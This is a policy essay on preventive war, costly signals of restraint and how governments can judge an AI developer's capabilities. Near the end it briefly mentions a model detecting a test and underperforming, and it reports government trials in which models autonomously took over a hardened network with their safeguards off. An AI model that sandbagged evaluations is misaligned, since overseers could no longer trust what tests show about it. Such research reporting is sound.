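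Many players also hurt themselves by being too pessimistic. In situations where a rational benign player would have cooperated in the first round, 43.4% of players cheated. In one of the high-trust conditions, cooperating in the first round was worth $0.91 on average, while cheating was worth $0.65. Players who cheated in such situations were slower to revise their view of a partner who had cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for players who cooperated.

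Experienced officials may do better than students, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge. But the game was also easier than real life because neither player grew stronger between rounds. It probably gives a fair idea of how well reassurance works in favorable conditions. A government that hedges should expect to learn something from a rival's restraint, though less than the equations predict, and to have some officials who ignore what they see. The next section discusses how a leading developer might choose signals that even pessimistic rivals would believe.

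### When the other side keeps stalling

A rising side that doesn't want to reveal its aims can also stall. In talks over inspections or limits on computing power, an AI developer could cite many plausible reasons for delay, such as legal review, trade secrets or a minister's travel. Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, models a government that can't tell an excuse from a real obstacle. The other side may be rising and use the delay to finish growing, or it may be static, in which case it wants a quick deal and any delay is accidental.

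In Dong's illustrative example, two sides are dividing something worth 1, and accidents hold up the talks 45% of the time. The government gets 0.5 if it fights, or 0.66 if it waits and its rival is static. If a rising rival would double its expected share from a war, from 0.35 to 0.7, the government would get only 0.38 by waiting against that rival. It should therefore attack once it thinks the chance of facing a rising rival is above 57%.

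Suppose the government's suspicion that its rival is rising starts at 30%. A rising rival always stalls, and one that isn't rising is delayed by accident 45% of the time. After one delay, Bayes' rule gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45), or 49%, and the government waits. If accidents are independent and the threshold for attacking doesn't change, a second delay raises the figure to 68%, and the government attacks. In Dong's longer version of the game, the rival may need several rounds to finish growing. Suspicion still increases with every delay, provided that in each round an accidental delay is less likely than a rising rival failing to finish growing.

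When a government cannot tell why a rival has delayed, the result can be peace or war, depending on how suspicious the government was at the start. With these figures, if its initial suspicion is below 37.5%, it tolerates a single delay, and the rival can complete its rise in peace. Between 37.5% and 57%, it attacks after any delay, including an innocent one. If it could tell accidental delays from deliberate ones, a rising rival facing that level of suspicion would not stall on purpose, and there would be no war.

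Dong applies the model to Japan, which twice faced a stalling opponent. In August 1903, Japan opened talks with Russia over Manchuria and Korea. Russia took 52 days to make its first counter-proposal and about six weeks to make its second. The Russians explained that their emperor was on holiday, then that the empress was ill, then that they had to consult the viceroy at Port Arthur. Russia was building railways and bases in the region during the talks, and in December the Russian emperor remarked that time was on Russia's side. By January 1904, Japanese leaders agreed that Russia was stalling while it built up its forces, and in February they went to war.

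In January 1915 Japan presented China with twenty-one demands that would have given it control over much of the Chinese government. China's foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, pleaded poor health and a busy schedule, and got the meetings cut from daily to three times a week. Each meeting lasted three hours, with about one hour spent on tea and cigarettes. Chinese diplomats leaked the demands to Britain and the United States. By May both countries were objecting, and Japan dropped the worst of its terms. Some Japanese officers had wanted to use force, but the government did not think China could become stronger, so it saw little danger in the delay.

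The contrast fits the theory, but Dong chose the two cases to illustrate the theory, so they can't test it. Japan's foreign minister was already complaining in September 1903 that Russia only wanted to delay, so the following months may have served to prepare for war as much as to settle the question. And in 1915 Japan had an alliance with Britain to lose.

The size of the expected shift is the part of the model that matters most for AI. If the rising rival could expect 0.9 from a later war instead of 0.7, the threshold for attack would drop from 57% to 36%, and a government that started at 30% would attack after the first delay. When a few months can change the balance a great deal, even ordinary delays by an honest developer's lawyers and committees could lead to an attack. A government can ease the problem by agreeing in advance on deadlines and acceptable excuses, so that accidental delays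 are rarer and easier to recognise.

### Putting off the choice, or refusing to guess

Some governments wait for worse reasons than wanting to learn more. The political scientist David Edelstein argues that leaders with short time horizons tend to put off hard choices about rising powers, because cooperation brings benefits now, confrontation would do immediate harm, and the danger is distant and uncertain. A patient rising power is happy to go along with the delay.

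Suppose acting now requires a sacrifice of 10 and would prevent an average loss of 30 in eight years. A leader who discounts the future by 20% a year values that protection at only 5, and waits. The same leader would act when the danger was four years away if the sacrifice were still 10, but by then it has probably grown. From outside, this looks just like waiting for evidence. One difference is that a government that is really waiting for evidence can name the finding that would make it act.

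Edelstein's argument may apply less well to AI than to the rise of Germany or China, which took decades. If forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are roughly right, the danger would arrive while today's leaders are still in office. Their short horizons would then give them no reason to delay, though they might still delay because they doubted the forecasts.

Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, would tell governments to judge the rising side by its power rather than guess at its intentions. They hold that states can almost never be confident of one another's aims and must prepare for the worst. They think signals of goodwill are either so easy to send that hostile states send them too, or so dangerous that benign states won't.

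Preparing for the worst goes too far as a rule for rational governments. Suppose that in this section's first example there was a 5% chance that the rising state's aims were unlimited, and that otherwise one concession would satisfy it. A government that conceded once and fought only if a second demand came would lose 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 12.5 on average. A government that prepared for the worst would fight at once and lose 40. Acting on the odds can therefore greatly reduce a government's expected loss even when it is far from certain about a rival's aims.

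Yoder and Haynes accept offensive realism at most as a description of how some people behave, and their more pessimistic students give it some support. The case for it is stronger when a mistake would be irreversible. If trusting the wrong rival meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 50, a 5% chance of hostility would be enough to justify the war, which meant a loss of 40. People who believe AI could give a decisive strategic advantage think a mistake would be that serious. But governments can't apply a rule based only on power unless they can measure power, and for AI they often can't.

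## Whether the leader can make its restraint believable

The models so far have mostly dealt with what the follower should do, but the leader can influence that choice, because a government that expects to survive its rival's success has much less reason to attack first. Patell and Guest examine what the United States could do to create that expectation. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other states' survival, even with AI systems that would make doing so easy. A leader restrained in this sense can still race ahead. Patell and Guest argue that the United States would be protecting itself from a preventive war, not making an undue concession to adversaries, as critics might claim. At points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning, for much the same reason.

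A promise of restraint does little by itself to make a leader believable, because a hostile leader can make it as easily as a peaceful one. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes, reported a vaguer remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Even if both sides kept it, it would not remove the fear of domination, since a human could order the attack.

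### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an act that is informative because a sender misrepresenting itself would find it too costly. Fearon described two kinds in the 1990s. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's distinction combines two questions, whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The answers allow four combinations.

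| Signal | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A one-off research programme to make models refuse to help attack other states |
| Installment cost | Later | No | A binding commitment to fund that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes: the sender recovers it by keeping its word | AI chips deposited abroad, which the leader loses if it breaks its promise |
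| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty, with disgrace for breaking it |

Most real signals combine more than one type of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over territory. The signal cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. All four kinds made the threat more believable when the cost was 10, but only reducible costs did when it was 2. This result is mildly encouraging for proposals such as the chip deposit, but the participants were judging a threat to fight, and a promise not to dominate may be harder to believe.

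### Why an aggressive leader would pay too

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling model to a leader about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The leader is either aggressive or restrained, and a restrained leader would gain nothing by dominating the follower. The leader sends a signal, and the follower then attacks or waits. If the follower waits, the leader gets its advantage and decides whether to use it.

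As an invented example, suppose each side would lose 30 units in a preventive war, an aggressive leader would gain 100 by dominating the follower, and the follower would lose 100 if dominated. The follower should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 / 100, or 30%. Suppose its estimate is higher, and only a large sunk cost borne by the leader would change its mind.

A restrained leader would give up as much as 30 to be left alone, since a war would leave it 30 worse off. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 130, because being left alone spares it the war and also lets it gain 100. An aggressive leader would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would. If the follower demands more than 30, the restrained leader refuses first, so a leader that gave up 50 would, if anything, look aggressive.

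Installment costs fail for the same reason. An aggressive leader expects to cover them from the 100 it will have gained, or to stop paying once nobody can force it to continue.

A hostile leader gains more than a benign one from being believed when it promises restraint. This reverses the usual logic of signalling in a crisis, where a state that really means to fight for a territory values it more than a bluffer does, so it will sacrifice more to prove its resolve.

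The result applies to pure payments. Closing down an offensive cyber unit would also reduce a leader's ability to dominate, which an aggressive leader would mind more than a restrained one. The research in the table has a different weakness, because developers want obedient models anyway and would fund much of it even if they had no wish to reassure a rival.

### A penalty for breaking the promise

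Tying hands can work in the model if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. With a penalty of 60, an aggressive leader would make the promise, break it and still come out 40 ahead. With a penalty of 100 or more, it would gain nothing by breaking the promise. Both types of leader would then make the promise, so the follower still couldn't tell them apart, but it wouldn't need to because neither type would have a reason to break it.

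The promise would reveal the leader's type only under more unusual conditions. The aggressive leader would have to prefer an early war to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it feared the follower would catch up. The penalty would also have to be at least 130. The follower would then recognise an aggressive leader by its refusal to promise, and would attack it.

A penalty of 100 has no obvious source. The usual candidate is audience costs, meaning what leaders lose at home or abroad by breaking their word. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it, and other countries might be unable to punish a state with a decisive advantage.

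Experiments have produced mixed results. Yoder cites studies in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent, while Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei in which audience costs made assurances credible. Yoder's explanation for the weaker results is plausible: publics often care about a national reputation for toughness, and allies can punish a broken promise only if they can leave without doing themselves too much harm.

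Yoder also notes that sincere states usually lose something by showing restraint. A state that intends to carry out a threat loses nothing by staking its reputation on it, because it won't back down. But if the United States gave up an AI weapon to reassure China, it would also lack that weapon against Russia. Sincere leaders therefore tend to send weak signals of restraint, which hostile leaders can easily copy.

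Congress could make a first strike politically riskier at home by demanding a say beforehand. The law would need careful wording to cover AI weapons. A war powers bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run cyberattack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that the weapons were coming.

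### When power and people change

Patell and Guest identify two problems that affect every kind of signal. One is the power-shift problem: a signal has to remain believable after the leader has become much stronger. By then, the leader's past conduct may be a poor guide to what it will do, and penalties set today may look small. For example, a deposit worth 5% of the American economy today would equal only 1% of it if AI made the economy five times larger.

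The type-shift problem is that a restrained leader may not stay restrained. Officials leave, and those who remain may want more as they become able to get it. Even a follower that knew today's leader was restrained should attack if the chance of a change exceeded its loss from war divided by its loss from domination, which is 30% here. If there were a 10% chance each year of a lasting turn towards aggression, the cumulative chance would be 27% after three years and 34% after four. So the follower could wait if it expected the advantage to arrive within three years, but not if it expected to be at the leader's mercy in the fourth. Regular diplomacy helps a little, because each meeting gives new evidence of what the current officials want.

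Patell and Guest's appendix extends this argument to promises backed by penalties, which seems too strong. A penalty that outweighs an aggressive leader's gain would also restrain a leader who turned aggressive later. It would fail only if that leader valued dominance more than the follower had allowed for, or found a way to escape the penalty.

### Chips abroad, locked weapons and obedient models

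Because reputation is too weak a penalty, Patell and Guest consider more drastic measures, which they admit are far outside normal security policy.

One way for the leader to make its restraint believable is escrow, in which a third party holds the leader's assets and keeps them if the leader breaks its word. AI chips would work better than money, because the leader could wait until it got the money back and then attack. The United States could house large numbers of chips in a country it doesn't control and still use them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival.

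The main difficulty is depositing enough. In the example, the chips would have to be worth 100 to an aggressive leader, or 200 if it had an even chance of taking them back by force. The host could threaten to destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so that the leader would have to strike two places at once. But once the leader has used the chips to design its weapons, losing them would no longer deter it. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, but a government willing to subjugate its rivals would probably accept losing some of them.

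Automatic penalties would lock or destroy some of the leader's own assets if sensors detected that it had struck first. A simple version is a switch that cuts the power to important military datacentres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure: a complaint by any party started a clock, and United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The main difficulty with a mechanical version is false triggers. If a rival could fake evidence of a strike, it could disable the leader's datacentres without attacking them. An override would prevent that, but the leader could also use it after actually striking first.

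Other proposals would take away the leader's ability to dominate instead of punishing the leader afterwards. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees. Such guarantees would largely avoid the type-shift problem, since it wouldn't matter who was in charge.

Active shields, an idea Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The weapon has to detect an attack on its own, so its owner might fake one to unlock it, or a rival might hide a real one to keep it locked. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace is easier to build, because it only has to detect its own location. With either design, the rival would need to be sure that most of the leader's arsenal was restricted this way and that nobody was building replacements without the locks.

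The leader could also change the AI itself. Developers publish model specifications, which describe how they want their systems to behave, and these could include respect for other states' sovereignty. This would be a useful signal even if it were easy to get around, but it would be a much weaker guarantee, because training doesn't reliably make models follow their specifications and anyone who holds a model's files can cheaply remove its refusals. To rely on this commitment, the rival would have to check that the models it knew about were safe and that there were no others.

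Hardware might eventually make such limits harder to remove. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that could enforce rules on the AI they run. States could use them to preserve the balance of power, or only to guarantee that a leader's AI would not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, even if the balance shifted. The technology may take several years to develop, and some forecasters think less time than that remains.

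Even a perfectly enforced guarantee that an AI would refuse to design weapons would leave two loopholes. The AI could still make discoveries in physics or chemistry that engineers then turned into weapons, and it could help build a successor that did not refuse. To close the second loophole, each system would have to pass the guarantee on to the next, which would make it harder for developers to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

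### How much reassurance a doubtful rival needs

All this assumes that the follower expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage. Real governments are less sure, which makes the leader's task much easier. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the leader would get it first, and an 80% chance that the leader would then use it to dominate. The chance of domination is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, which is above the 30% at which the follower should attack. If the leader's measures reduced the last estimate from 80% to 65%, the chance of domination would fall to 27% and the follower could wait. If the follower were certain that the advantage was possible and that the leader would get it first, the leader would have to reduce that estimate to 30%.

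Partial measures can plausibly achieve the smaller reduction, although the formal model gives a different result because it includes only one kind of aggressive leader. In practice, aggressive leaders would differ in how much they value dominance. If some valued it at 100 and others at 50, a penalty of 60 would stop the second kind. The follower doesn't know which kind it faces, so the penalty should somewhat lower its estimate of the chance that the leader will seek dominance.

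How long the advantage would last also matters. If the follower expected to catch up eventually, it might expect to lose 60 from domination instead of 100. The threshold for attack would then rise from 30% to 50%, and the follower could wait without any reassurance. The leader would also have to keep its promises only until the follower caught up.

Waiting is also less risky for a follower that expects some warning. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if American progress towards a decisive advantage took months to years, China would probably notice the trend in time, though an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could take it by surprise.

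History gives the follower some evidence about the leader's intentions. The United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly after 1945 to conquer the world, which Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute to ethical, political and normative constraints. Its arsenal was small in those years, so it gave up less by holding back than the word "monopoly" suggests. Its more recent conduct points the other way. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which favours a less interventionist foreign policy, describes overseas raids and threats to seize territory in the first year of Trump's second term. Such conduct does not help the United States build a reputation for restraint, which would make its promises of restraint easier to believe.

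The follower's doubts can also disappear. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which is useful for preventing accidents. But Trump also said that the United States led by at least a year, would not slow down and did not want to "open it up" to China, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. If remarks like these raised the follower's estimate of the leader's chance of getting there first from 70% to 90%, the chance of domination would rise from 27% back to 35%, undoing the reassurance. A leader that wants its rival to wait should avoid boasting about its lead.

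### Mutual assurance, or no trust at all

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states cannot rely on a rival not to use superintelligence against them, and that American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. They propose that states instead threaten to sabotage superintelligence projects, a proposal that a later section examines.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about bare promises, and the argument about sunk costs supports them. But a follower can wait without trusting the leader if it thinks the chance of domination is low enough. Their pessimism depends heavily on their view of the technology. They expect that fully automated AI research could turn one state's small lead into an overwhelming one, probably within months or years. If a follower agreed with them, it would put the first two probabilities in the example close to 100%,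 and it would have to rely almost entirely on the leader's reassurance to justify waiting.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, instead expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will on the rest. He proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan therefore also includes better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, resilience through stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and AI facilities that could survive an attack.

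Mazarr wrote in February 2026. Later that year METR found an acceleration at Anthropic, which makes his gradual path look less certain. His point about unevenness has held up better, since new weapons still have to be tested and manufactured. The promise not to attack is the weakest part of the plan, because a follower would be most tempted to break it when it most feared domination. Resilience is stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. A follower that could survive the worst the leader could do would lose less by waiting, and a leader whose datacentres could survive an attack would be a less tempting target.

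Mazarr would have the United States make its AI facilities more resilient by hardening them, dispersing them and hiding some of them, but hiding them could backfire. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation. Hiding seems worse, because a rival cannot tell whether a datacentre is hidden for protection or for a secret weapons programme. In Debs and Monteiro's game, a fall in the chance of detection from 80% to 79% was enough to end an assured peace. A leader that wants its rival to wait should protect its datacentres with defences and spare capacity that the rival can see.

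## What outsiders can establish about a developer's capabilities today

A developer can let rivals see its defences and spare capacity, but they will find it much harder to learn what its AI can do, and the developer controls most of the evidence. It may want to publicise impressive results to attract customers, or hide them to protect discoveries from competitors and avoid alarming governments. It can also benefit from exaggeration. Anthropic's share price rose 15% in late November 2026 amid rumours that AI had broken RSA, the encryption behind online banking, as Metz notes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. No laboratory had claimed to have broken it. Developers sometimes exaggerate by mistake. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* describes how an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematics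 problems, when it had found existing solutions in the literature.

A developer may not know what its own models can do either. *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, in The Standard, reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". If the company has stopped testing this, it can't tell a government what encryption its models could break.

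### When doubt itself deters

Secrecy can also protect a side that lacks the capability others suspect it has. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that can refuse weapons inspections and a big power that may attack it. One of its examples is Saddam Hussein, who kept outsiders unsure whether he had weapons of mass destruction, both when he had them and when he no longer did.

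The small power first decides in secret whether to invest in advanced weapons, and the investment may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power attacks or holds back. The small power doesn't know whether the big power is a dove, which never attacks; a hawk, which attacks even an armed target; or an opportunist, which would attack only an unarmed one. The big power can't rule out that the small power is reckless and might share its weapons with terrorists.

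A small power's refusal of inspections doesn't show whether it is armed. An unarmed power refuses because inspections would expose its weakness and invite opportunists to attack, while an armed one may refuse because showing its weapons could make it look reckless.

Suppose an opportunist gains 20 by attacking an unarmed target, loses 40 by attacking an armed one, and loses 10 by leaving an armed one alone. If there is a 40% chance that the target is armed, attacking is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4 and holding back is worth 0.4 × −10 = −4, so the opportunist has no reason to prefer either. Suppose also that the big power has a 50% chance of being an opportunist and a 10% chance of being a hawk, that investment succeeds 90% of the time, and that hidden weapons are worth their cost only if the chance of attack is at least 30%. If the chance of recklessness is small enough to ignore, the results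 are roughly these:

| | Weapons always visible | Weapons always hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Small power invests | 100% | 44% |
| Small power is armed | 90% | 40% |
| Big power attacks | 15% | 30% |
| Average result for an opportunist | −7 | −4 |

When weapons are visible, the small power always invests in them, because it would face a 60% chance of attack if it were unarmed. When they are hidden, it needs to arm only often enough to keep opportunists unsure. All three kinds of big power are better off when weapons are hidden, because they face an armed rival less often. But the small power suffers twice as many attacks, some by opportunists who would have held back if they had known it was armed.

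Doubt about whether a small power is armed can replace weapons only when weapons are moderately expensive. If they cost too much, the small power wouldn't build them even if others could see them, so inspections do no harm. If they cost very little, it builds them anyway. Hawks must also be rare, because doubt doesn't deter them. If investment succeeded only half the time, the opportunist in the example would gain 5 on average when weapons were visible, because it would often find an unarmed target. Baliga and Sjöström find that opportunists may then demand inspections that both doves and hawks would prefer to avoid.

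Most frontier developers are close to the case where weapons cost very little, because customers pay for much of the capability. Tolerating their secrecy would therefore do little to restrain them. Doubt about capabilities is more useful to a follower, which might deter a stronger rival by letting the rival suspect that it has a secret system. But *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. Bluffing to deter the first adversary could provoke the second to attack.

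### Proofs that anyone can check

No government has inspectors like those in the model. The nearest thing is a mathematical proof that a computer can check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives 42% for the main results.

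A developer can't fake a proof that the Lean proof checker accepts. OpenAI's other manuscripts need expert readers, who are scarce. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error and also revised fourteen. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable.

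A correct proof doesn't show how it was found. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI has not named the model or published its prompts. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but outsiders can't check that. The figure matters to a government because a company can run a system on thousands of problems if each takes only a few hours, whereas a system that needs months of expert help is much less useful. OpenAI's main claim, that AI wrote the papers, is safe to accept because it is hard to believe the company secretly employed enough mathematicians to write 722 papers in so many fields. How much computing power and human help the papers took is less certain.

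OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each family of results came from one problem, about one in eleven problems led to results the company thought worth publishing. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would show outsiders where the model is weak.

The manuscripts probably understate OpenAI's abilities. They show the least that one model could do when OpenAI ran it, and the company chose when to release them. In September it had said that the model had solved more than 100 open problems but had not named them, so for weeks outsiders had nothing to check. The proofs are a poor guide to military value, because a war plan can't be verified with a proof checker like Lean. The clearest exception is codebreaking, where a mathematical discovery can have direct military uses.

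### Expert review: the encryption scare of November 2026

On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results that an unreleased Claude model had found. The US government also received drafts. The main result was a new attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. These problems involve lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

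Rumours spread before Anthropic published anything. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* traces them to small clues. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer drew attention to a new panel of cryptographers, and hours later the organiser of an MIT workshop changed the title of a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Elon Musk then said he had heard that RSA was broken, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claim. The clues were weak evidence about RSA, because cryptographers would have been just as discreet about a flaw in something else.

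Anthropic released four papers on 30 November, and the panel published its verdict the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the attack is far slower than existing attacks on the standards as people use them. Even against the weakest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The attack gains its advantage as each component of the lattice grows, but the standards keep the components at a fixed size and add more of them for greater security. Knodel points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break a code. A computer can check the proof, but experts still have to work out what it means for security.

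Governments responded within three days. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to switch faster to encryption that resists quantum computers. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards but would retire older ones sooner, without giving dates. Britain kept its timetable. These were sensible reactions to uncertain evidence, because the switch was already under way and governments needed it whether or not AI soon broke the older codes.

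Some of the evidence behind the American response remains secret. AI companies had also told the US government about discoveries that affect encryption now in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency has said that these discoveries are separate from the lattice papers. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the US agencies did not say which systems were involved. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, and governments outside the small group that knows the details have to decide how far to trust that judgement.

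Expert reviewers can establish what a disclosed result means, but they can judge only what the developer gives them. A company that had found a practical way to break RSA would have strong reasons not to publish it. In July Anthropic disclosed attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) said that neither attack affected systems in use. Several harmless disclosures could mean that the models have found nothing more serious, or that companies are withholding their more serious findings.

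CIRG therefore asks laboratories to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent. Anthropic says it found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, which is more reassuring if it searched for months than for an afternoon. This finding may also become outdated, because CIRG expects others to improve the new attack.

The review is probably too reassuring, but the rumours were far too alarming. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), asked why Anthropic had left it to outsiders like him to calm people down. The question was fair, because Anthropic could have said days earlier, without helping attackers, that its papers did not affect RSA.

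### Government tests of attack skills

Government testers can measure a model's capabilities themselves rather than rely on the best results its developer selects. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

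The models started without login credentials on a machine connected to the network, and had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%.

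The models could perform quite differently against a real network. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and nobody was defending the test network. A setup error let them reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Unlike most organisations' networks, the test network was also small and had no cloud services. All of this could make the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. On the other hand, AISI says better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and it thinks the models can probably do more than it saw.

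A developer would struggle to fake success in a test run on the testers' own network. Faking weakness is easier, because the developer could submit a less capable version of the model, or the model might detect the test and underperform. Success is therefore much stronger evidence that a model has a capability than failure is that it lacks one.

This test is more relevant to military value than the mathematics is, because armed forces and spies break into networks. But AISI tested models that the public can already use in a restricted form, so the results don't show what OpenAI's unreleased systems can do. A foreign government would learn even less from its own tests, because without OpenAI's help it would have to test the models with their safeguards on.

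The result also shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to beat Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but progress was still faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. AISI now thinks that models anyone can download may have similar skills in 2027. A government that relied on last year's assessment would have been badly wrong. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to revisit assessments made in 2025 or earlier.

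### Buildings, chips and electricity

AISI can't test a model that a foreign developer keeps to itself, but outsiders can estimate the computing power available to train one. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI datacentres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

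A large datacentre is hard to hide, and building an empty one to mislead observers would be expensive. The estimate is therefore good evidence that nobody is training a model at Horinger on the scale that Colossus 2 allows. It is weaker evidence about China as a whole, because developers can spread training over several sites, rent chips abroad or use smuggled ones. For the same reasons, judging a Chinese developer by this one site would probably underestimate it, but would overestimate it if many of the chips were idle or serving customers.

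Computing power also affects how soon a developer can reach a given level of capability more than whether it can reach it. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for the same result to a third of the previous year's amount every year. In about 2.4 years, a site with 7% of the largest site's capacity could then train what the largest site can train today. If someone stole the methods or the model itself, it might take much less time.

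No one can tell from looking at a data center what the chips inside are doing, because the same chips can serve a chatbot and help plan a cyberattack on the same day.

### Benchmarks and real work

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, are the most convenient evidence because they put many models on one scale. They are also among the easiest to distort, because a developer can train its model on similar questions, or on the questions themselves if they leak, and can publish only its best scores.

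Even an honest benchmark score can mislead. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

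Benchmark scores probably overstate how well these models do the work of a research office, and they can hide a large difference between two models. But Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, and a model that fails to meet its standard can still be dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra fell well short of that standard, yet it broke into AISI's hardened network in all twelve attempts. Judging it by the office work would have led a government to underestimate it as a cyber weapon, while the break-ins might have led one to expect far too much of it as a researcher. To estimate military value, a government needs tests that resemble the military task, and it can run those only on models it can get.

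### The proposal for a shared measure

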